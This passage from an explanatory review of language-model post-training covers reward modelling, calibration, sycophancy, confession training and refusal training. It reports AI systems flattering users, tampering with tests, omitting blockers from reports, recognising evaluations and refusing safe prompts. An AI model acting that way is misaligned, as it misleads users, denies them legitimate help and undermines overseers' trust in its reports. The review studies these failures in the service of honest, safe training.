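Developers often have a model write the rubric, but the quality of these rubrics varies. *CDRRM* (2026) notes that generated criteria tend to be coarse and to overlap. For example, a rubric that lists "clear", "easy to follow" and "well organised" separately counts much the same quality three times. *C2* (2026) reports that a reward model trained to reason before judging became less accurate when it also used rubrics it had written itself.

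Many of these systems still depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting verdict matches a preference label. The labels can show which criteria predict the winner, but not how much better the winner is. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge compare two responses using criteria adapted to the task, then combines the verdicts outside the judge.

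Whitfill and Slocum collected the margin directly from people. They showed five annotators more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. No money changed hands. The annotators said that this took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing a winner. In one example, a full answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a response that contained only an error message. In another, a more informative explanation of the nuclear family was worth 0.13 more than an accurate but less formal one. (These amounts are adjusted for differences between annotators.) If w is the stated payment for replacing y with y′, the reward model's loss becomes

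L = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

so it has to learn the size of each improvement as well as its direction.

To test whether this helps, they created pairs of imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, which let annotators say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected a preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and there the payments were right 91.7 per cent of the time and DPO 33.3 per cent. (A tie counted as right for both.)

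They also trained Mistral 7B on the full dataset and measured how often each version favoured the preferred response in new pairs.

| New pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The payments hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but the pairs it got right were more often the ones people cared about most. The gains on substance were small, and both versions remained below 50 per cent on it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent. The advantage was much larger in a simulation that used exact margins from an existing reward model, where training on margins reached a higher average reward after 2,000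 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This suggests that much of the potential benefit depends on how accurately people can state the margin.

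## Honesty and calibration

Suppose we ask two models when a small museum opened, and both correctly answer 1931. One has seen the date in several documents, while the other has never seen it and guessed a plausible year. An automatic check gives both answers full marks, and a judge with the museum's website open has no reason to prefer either. But only the first model should have stated the date without hedging. An honest answer from the second would have been "I don't know" or "probably the 1930s".

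Whether an answer is honest, unlike whether it is correct, depends on what the particular model has stored, and people who write or judge responses usually can't see that.

### Demonstrations by a writer who can't see what the model knows

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, argued that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, he said a pretrained model holds a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it to read answers off that graph. A demonstration that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction teaches the model to state a fact it already has. But if a demonstration gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never mentioned that film, the model learns to answer without having the fact.

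Goldberg (2023) makes the argument at more length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limiting it to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge and excluding tasks such as summarising a text or writing a story. When a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, the model may simply memorise that answer, which is harmless but of little use, since nobody can write a demonstration for every question. It may instead generalise and learn to invent answers.

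In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. When those answers contained facts that a smaller model lacked, it learned to guess. But it could also learn to decline questions it had the facts to answer, because ChatGPT had declined them.

Reinforcement learning scores what the model itself wrote. Goldberg argues that although a guess will sometimes be right, over many questions guesses mostly score badly and recalled facts mostly score well, so the model does better by relying on what it knows or abstaining. He counts any training with an outside score as reinforcement learning, including training in which someone picks the best of several answers, so his argument also covers preference comparisons.

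One reader of Goldberg's note objected that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than those that were then trained with RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The objection is weaker than it looks because InstructGPT measured how often models made things up on tasks such as summarising, where a model adds something that isn't in the text it was given, and Goldberg had excluded those tasks.

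A second, stronger objection is that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so a demonstration about *Solo* might just teach the model the title. To some extent it does, although in experiments on fine-tuning with new facts, models learned the facts slowly and lost some of what they had known. That loss is different from the damage Schulman predicted, which concerns what a model does with questions whose answers it never had.

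Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Schulman's account in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. As test questions became less familiar, the models' answers became more like the responses in the unfamiliar training examples. When the researchers replaced the specific answers in those examples with "I don't know", the models said that instead of giving specific answers. This supports Schulman's account, but it also shows that demonstrations can teach a model to admit ignorance, provided someone first finds out which questions are unfamiliar to it.

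*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this on a large scale. Meta had the model generate questions about passages from its pretraining data and answer each one several times, then used a model to check the answers against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Meta trained the model to decline the question. These were ordinary demonstrations, but their content depended on what the model had got wrong. So Goldberg's conclusion that developers *must* use reinforcement learning seems too strong. Developers need data based on the model's own answers, and they need to collect it again whenever further training changes which questions the model can answer correctly.

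This assumes that a model has some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were true, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of task. Schulman believed that a few demonstrations could teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt, and that reinforcement learning could then teach it when to use them.

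### Pairs ranked by accuracy

Comparisons between a model's own responses meet Goldberg's condition. Whether they teach honesty then depends on how the judge chooses.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used fact-checking instead of human judges to decide which response in a pair was better. They sampled several responses to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography, had a language model split each response into single claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the response in each pair with the larger share of supported claims. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model made 58 per cent fewer factual errors in biographies and 40 per cent fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF.

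They also tried a version with no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, put it to the model repeatedly and measured how often the same answer came back. A birthplace the model has stored tends to come back every time, while an invented one changes from sample to sample. They labeled responses full of stable claims as preferred. This version also reduced errors, though the labels contained no facts from outside the model. The improvement had to come from the model saying more of what it held consistently and less of what it was making up, which is close to honesty as Ren and colleagues define it.

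A model can also raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer claims. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite pressure in ordinary preference learning, where reward models favour long, detailed responses and so encourage claims at the edge of what the language model knows. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model rewarded only for accuracy can score well with vague or barely relevant answers. They used reinforcement learning on fresh responses to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together. Over six tests, the share of false claims fell by 23 percentage points on average and the amount of detail rose by 23 per cent.

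A comparison can teach a model to be more truthful when the label is based on a check of the claims in the responses, but most preference data is labeled without such a check.

### Judges who prefer to be agreed with

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined what such judges had rewarded, using about 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. A language model described how the two responses in each pair differed, and the researchers worked out which differences predicted the winner. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also helped a response win, so the same dataset encouraged both truthfulness and sycophancy.

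They then wrote cases in which a user states a misconception. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written response that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It did better when the correction came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher nearly half the time. On these, human judges chose the endorsement over the explained correction about a third of the time.

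These errors do more damage than random ones because the prompt often reveals what the user thinks. Suppose some judges believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney and others believe it is Melbourne. Their mistakes would partly cancel out if the model had no way to distinguish between the judges. But a user who writes "I'm sure it's Sydney" reveals which wrong answer they will prefer, and a single rule, "agree with the user", then predicts labels on thousands of unrelated subjects. Training on these labels rewards the model for following the rule even when it could give the correct answer, Canberra.

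Preference comparisons aren't the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that only some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

Judges can be misled even when they have no opinion of their own. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems.

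These numbers are probably too high. A 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, argues that flaws in the setup exaggerated the effect. It reports a repeat of one of the simulated experiments and attributes all of the observed reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) to two of those flaws. It does not include a rerun of the tests with people, and it describes the underlying risk as plausible, especially for future models. The original study is still reasonable evidence that hurried judges can approve wrong answers, but poor evidence of how much RLHF makes this worse.

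### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy followed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of a user who told the model they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

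The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

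OpenAI's tests before release also relied on user approval. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the trial figures are good.

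This episode is narrower evidence than people often suggest when they cite it against RLHF in general. A thumbs-up rates a single response, so the new signal wasn't a preference comparison. Users comparing pairs of responses could have rewarded the same flattery, though. OpenAI doesn't say what made up its main reward signal, which may well have included comparisons. The mistakes were treating users' approval as a measure of quality and giving it too much weight.

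A better judge can reduce all the faults described so far. Developers can give judges more time, let them look things up, or hide the user's opinion from them. Training might also reduce judges' bias against expressed uncertainty. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the people who labelled preference data had this bias, and Leng and colleagues (2024) report in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the response's quality.

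### One outcome can't show a chance of 70 per cent

Schulman pointed out in his 2023 talk that a reward model built on rankings doesn't indicate how much better, or how much more correct, one answer is than another. This causes trouble for calibration even if the judge is patient, knows every answer and wants the model's stated confidence to be accurate.

Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of a group of questions, with no way of telling beforehand which answers are wrong. For each question, it writes two responses with the same answer, one stating 100 per cent confidence and the other 70 per cent. The judge looks up the correct answer and picks the response whose confidence was closer to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Squared error is a standard measure of this distance.

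| Outcome | How often | Squared error of "100%" | Squared error of "70%" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 70% | 0 | 0.09 | "100%" |
| Answer is wrong | 30% | 1 | 0.49 | "70%" |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.21 | |

The overconfident response wins 70 per cent of the comparisons by a small margin (0.09) and loses the rest by a large one (0.51), so its average error is almost 50 per cent larger. Because it wins more often, a reward model that can't predict which answers are wrong gives it the same undeserved lead that the direct method of solving mathematics problems receives.

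Nothing here depends on the number 70. Whenever an answer turns out right, the higher of two stated confidences wins, and whenever it turns out wrong, the lower one does. If the model is right more than half the time, then, 100 per cent beats every other figure it could state. If it is right less than half the time, 0 per cent does. Comparisons of this kind teach a model to round its confidence up to certainty or down to nothing. By contrast, if p is the true chance and q the stated one, the average squared error is

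(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Training on this score rewards calibration directly, because the first term is zero only when the model's output probability equals the true probability, and the second term is unavoidable.

Judging several answers at once can partly fix the problem with comparisons. Suppose one set of responses always states 100 per cent confidence, another always states 70 per cent, and the judge adds up each set's squared errors over the same questions. The set stating 70 per cent has the lower total as long as fewer than 85 per cent of the answers are right.

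| Questions in each comparison | How often the calibrated set wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 10 | 85% |

Two questions are just enough to reverse the preference, but one label then has to cover several answers. A developer could also calculate the average error for each way of stating confidence and label every pair by those averages, so that "70%" always wins. But those averages are already a graded score, which the developer could train on directly.

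Comparisons cause a similar problem when a model has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know". A sensible judge prefers a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining exactly as often as the model is right, so a reward model that can't check the answers will score answering higher whenever the chance of being right is above one half. That threshold may be fine for low-stakes questions, but a developer might want the model to give the dose of a medicine only when it is 95 per cent sure. A ranking can't express that requirement because it doesn't record how much better one response is than another. This is a simple case of the lost margin behind the impossibility theorem of Zhao and colleagues.

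OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The report doesn't separate the effect of comparisons from that of other training, so the lost margin is only one possible cause. Users also don't see these probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers, with about half the error of their internal probabilities.

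### Scores for confidence and abstention

Training on right-or-wrong checks alone doesn't solve the problem, since a lucky guess and a known fact earn the same reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer together with a confidence q, and scored the two by

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right and it honestly states q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This grows with p, so the model also has every reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

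Not every calibration score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared error, an honest model with a 20 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.30. It would get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence.

Models trained with the squared score were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, their average calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for models trained on correctness alone.

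Goldberg had suggested something similar for abstention in 2023, with a high score for a right answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a mistake. He warned that the balance would be hard to get right, since a model might start saying "I don't know" to everything. He also noticed that if a model never says "I don't know", there is nothing for the reward to reinforce, so he proposed beginning with some demonstrations of the phrase.

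Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a formula for the balance. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The developer can therefore choose the level of confidence at which the model should start answering. A threshold of 50 per cent calls for a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 75 per cent for 3 points and a threshold of 90 per cent for 9. They want the threshold stated in the question itself, so that one model can learn to be bold or careful as the situation requires.

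Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues surveyed the most influential benchmarks and found that nearly all graded this way. They argue that guessing persists because developers compete on these scores, and that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

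OpenAI's post about the paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two OpenAI models on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The last two columns below apply the formula to the post's figures, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Usual score | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

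The older model scores slightly higher on the usual measure, though it made almost three times as many mistakes. With the penalty for mistakes, even the newer model would have scored better if it had never answered.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models guess in the first place. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The model can avoid these errors by not giving a birthday, but the pretraining loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

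Experiments with abstention rewards have gone as the formula predicts. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave different rewards to right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, reasoning that a truthful model must be accurate and also recognise when it is unsure and abstain. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9 per cent across four benchmarks, compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

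These methods require known correct answers, at least during training, so they work better for dates and sums than for career advice. What a model learns from questions with short answers also may not carry over to a long report, where, as Schulman noted, there may be a single error among a hundred correct lines.

### Rewarding confessions separately

A model can also be dishonest about what it has done. It may skip a step, or tamper with a failing test to make it pass, and then report success. If one reward covers both the work and the report, the model gets a higher reward for hiding the problem convincingly than for admitting it.

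In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reward a model separately for doing a task and for reporting honestly on how it did it. The model first does the task and receives the usual reward. They then ask it for a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A separate judge scores only the honesty of the confession, and this score doesn't affect the task reward, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

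The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to score well. The researchers think this is plausible for serious misbehaviour, because the judge can use a true confession to see where to look, while a false one has to stay consistent with a record the judge can read. They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to make it invent facts, disobey instructions, cheat on tests or scheme. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases.

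That figure counts a model that behaved well as a success, so it isn't the share of misdeeds that went unconfessed. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and the model often confessed without it. When it failed to confess, it usually hadn't detected that it had done anything wrong. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a mistake it hasn't detected, and Goldberg described the same limit for facts. Confessions also don't change the original answer, so someone has to ask for them and read them.

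### Obstacles missing from reports

By late 2026, much of what users need a model to tell them is about work it did alone over several hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this failure under "Blocker Deception".

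A report that doesn't mention a missing file may contain no false sentence, so it could pass a test that counts only outright lies, like the one by Ren and colleagues. But the reader will still believe the work is complete. A judge comparing two finished reports would find the omission hard to see, and might well prefer the report that leaves out the problem. The file's absence does appear in the log of the model's actions, so a checker that reads the log could score whether the report mentions it, without guessing what the model knew.

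OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models must already have been able to notice and report these obstacles, but didn't do so by default. Reporting them looks like a good candidate for later training, since the behaviour can be described briefly and the model can already produce it. OpenAI's results don't show which training signal made the omissions more common.

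The test scores may be too favourable, since a model that reports a missing file because it suspects a test may not report one to a user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

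## Refusals and safety limits

A model that declines to explain how to break into a house has learned both how to refuse and which requests to refuse. Another model might give no useful help because it never learned anything about locks. Knowing how to refuse, knowing which requests to refuse, and having the dangerous ability each call for a different training signal. A few hundred demonstrations can teach a model how to refuse. Teaching it which requests to refuse is harder, and OpenAI has had more success there with written rules than with comparisons. Whether a model has a dangerous ability depends mostly on its pretraining text.

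### A few hundred demonstrations

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many demonstrations it takes to teach a model to refuse. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general-purpose ones. To make the safety demonstrations, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and respond safely, usually by refusing.

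Without added safety demonstrations, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding as few as 100 demonstrations made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000, between 2 and 5 per cent of the training set, made them much less harmful. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, and two other models gave similar results.

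The training also changed very little of the model. Bianchi and colleagues froze the original weights and used LoRA to adjust two matrices in each layer, which added about 2 million weights, or 0.03 per cent of the model's size. Those weights also stored what the model learned from the 20,000 ordinary demonstrations. This fits the last-layer experiment on Llama 2, in which retraining one layer removed every harmful answer that a safety test detected.

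So little training may have been enough because the model could already recognise many harmful claims. When Bianchi and colleagues asked the model without safety demonstrations whether it agreed with a hateful claim, it tended to disagree, but it wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. The demonstrations mainly had to teach the model to decline requests it could already judge harmful. Their effect depended partly on how the requests in them were worded. Models trained to refuse requests phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

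Refusal is easy to teach, and training can easily make a model too cautious. After training on 2,000 safety demonstrations, the LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few prompts of this kind. If nearly every demonstration with a violent word in the prompt ends in a refusal, a model can fit the data equally well by refusing because of the word or because of the intent, and more demonstrations of the same sort can't correct that.

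### Comparisons at the boundary

Comparisons ought to discourage needless refusals, because a judge can prefer an answer to a refusal. But a single label covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of rats. One response gives full instructions for using a poison, and the other only recommends calling a professional. A judge who picks the second gives the same label whether they think the poison is too dangerous or just found the first response hard to follow.

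Bianchi and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' 2022 work at Anthropic for the trade-off between these two goals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, list the same work among attempts to separate the two signals. Even with separate signals, the reward model still has to learn from the prompt whether a refusal should win, because refusals should nearly always lose when the judge is rating helpfulness on safe prompts and nearly always win on dangerous ones.

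Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators who knew the company's policies well rate four responses to each of several thousand safety-related prompts, then turned the ratings into comparisons. The first model trained on these comparisons got a perfect safety score, but it also refused every safe prompt in the test set.

The cause was the choice of responses. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. A reward model that favoured refusals would have been right about them three times out of four. These comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's data, but they were enough to ruin the result even if every label was correct.

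Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal. The next model answered most safe prompts, though it still refused about 15 per cent of them in later tests.

Annotators also filled gaps in their instructions from their own experience. In one experiment, some favoured responses that gave people in distress the number of an American crisis line, which doesn't help anyone in another country. Correcting such a preference often means collecting labels again.

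### Rules as the reward

Mu and colleagues then tried putting the policy into the reward itself. They broke the policy into short true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". A language model grades the response by estimating the probability that each statement is true. Which statements count as good depends on the prompt. The response should refuse a request for criminal advice briefly and without a lecture, reply sympathetically to someone who mentions self-harm but decline to give methods, and answer a safe question.

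The total reward adds these grades to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R(total) = R(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the grader's probability for statement i (a few terms combine several statements), and wᵢ is a weight. Each type of response has only about 20 weights.

Comparisons still have a part in this, because Mu and colleagues use them to set the weights. But the rules decide the order, and a model writes the responses to suit. For a dangerous prompt it writes one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one response that contains the forbidden material. The loss for each pair is

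L = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives the ideal refusal 2 points and the harmful response 2.5, the loss is 1.5, and the weights change until the refusal is ahead. With so few weights, about 300 prompts for each response type are enough, and a laptop can do the fitting in minutes. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

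In reinforcement learning, the grader lowers the reward whenever the model refuses needlessly. An ordinary reward model does this only if it has learned from suitable preference pairs.

| Training | No forbidden content, blind review | Safe prompts answered, blind review | No forbidden content, unsafe prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 94% | 98% | 69% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 85% | 99.8% |
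| With rules | 97% | 97% | 96% |

The reviewers in the blind test were members of the research team, and the grader that scored the last column uses the same statements as the training reward. Two other automatic tools gave a similar ranking. The rules clearly reduced needless refusals, but they also let harmful responses through more often than the human comparisons did. A developer who worries most about rare, serious failures might not accept that tradeoff.

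The rules make a policy easier to change. When Mu and colleagues added them to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the resulting model was safer and refused fewer safe prompts. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged 94 per cent of the statements correctly and the smallest 44 per cent. The method also suits refusals better than, say, essays, because it is much easier to check for an apology than for a good argument.

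### Reasoning from a written policy

Under this method the grader applies the policy, but the model being trained never reads it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model that has to infer a policy from labelled examples uses its data inefficiently and ends up with poorly placed boundaries. By the earlier estimates, a judge who matches the consensus 70 per cent of the time would need to make more than 8,000 comparisons to supply as much information as a 1,000-token policy.

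OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related prompts, each with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy, and recorded the model's answers and the reasoning behind them, which referred to the policy. OpenAI removed the policy from the input before fine-tuning the model on these records, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the policy.

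In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguises a request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The model works out the real request, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had only learned to react to certain words could easily miss such a request.

OpenAI reports that o1, the reasoning model it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at avoiding harmful answers and at answering harmless questions. Improving on both matters because a model can improve on one by getting worse at the other. But o1 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4o didn't, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the text of the policy.

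### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

A model can learn a policy thoroughly and still handle some requests badly if the policy allows only full answers and refusals. Many questions about biology or computer security are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail, and the user's purpose is often unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. It had learned to judge the request, although any danger lay in the details of the answer.

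They therefore changed what OpenAI rewards. Their method keeps the policy-based fine-tuning, but adds a third kind of response between answering and refusing, which gives general guidance without the dangerous details. In reinforcement learning, one model then grades how well the response complies with the policy (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains the problem and offers a safer alternative. The table uses invented scores for a request that involves some danger to show why the grades are multiplied.

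| Response | h | s | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General explanation with safer options | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If the reward were the average of the helpfulness and safety grades, the dangerous answer would score almost as well as the bare refusal. Because the reward is their product, a safety grade of zero makes it zero however helpful the answer is, and a model that refuses everything gets very little reward.

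The policy's test for questions about wrongdoing also changed, to whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but it should still refuse if the user has clearly said they intend harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with the older refusal training and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new model was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe on other prompts, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

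The new model's safe responses to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition. A separate test with human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy is more convincing. They judged 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the older method, and found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent.

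OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. On prompts related to biological risks, 15 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 43 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on constructive safe responses, and aims to have models explain more when they refuse, without changing which requests they refuse.

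### Taking knowledge out of the pretraining text

Researchers have repeatedly found that later changes to a model can undo its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. Preference comparisons and rules can make a model less likely to state dangerous information, but they don't reliably remove the information from the model. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take back the copies.

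Developers can change the pretraining text in several ways. Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text and marked it, so their models could learn from it without producing it by default. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a method that rewrites harmful text. One format is a conversation in which a parent and a child of middle-school age discuss all the original ideas. The parent explains why some of them are sensitive, and every line has to be harmless when read by itself. Both methods may change what a model is inclined to say, but neither is meant to keep it from learning the content, so they are unsuitable when a developer wants the model to lack that knowledge.

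O'Brien and colleagues removed such text altogether. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

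Filtering worked well in tests. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline. The models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the same study could withstand. Ordinary training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

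These tests measure knowledge that might contribute to a threat, which is much less than the ability to carry one out. Multiple-choice questions can also mislead. On the original version of the benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The models were also small and had fairly little training. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from those that remained.

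Filtering also has drawbacks that are hard to measure on a benchmark. Whether a document is harmful depends on its context, web text comes in many languages, and a strict filter removes useful science too. Before the main training begins, the developer has to decide what to remove, and restoring that knowledge later takes more training.

A more basic limitation is that a filtered model can still use information in its input. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave filtered models a passage containing each answer, the models did well. Retrieval can therefore supply the knowledge that filtering kept out. A safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences worked in every test.

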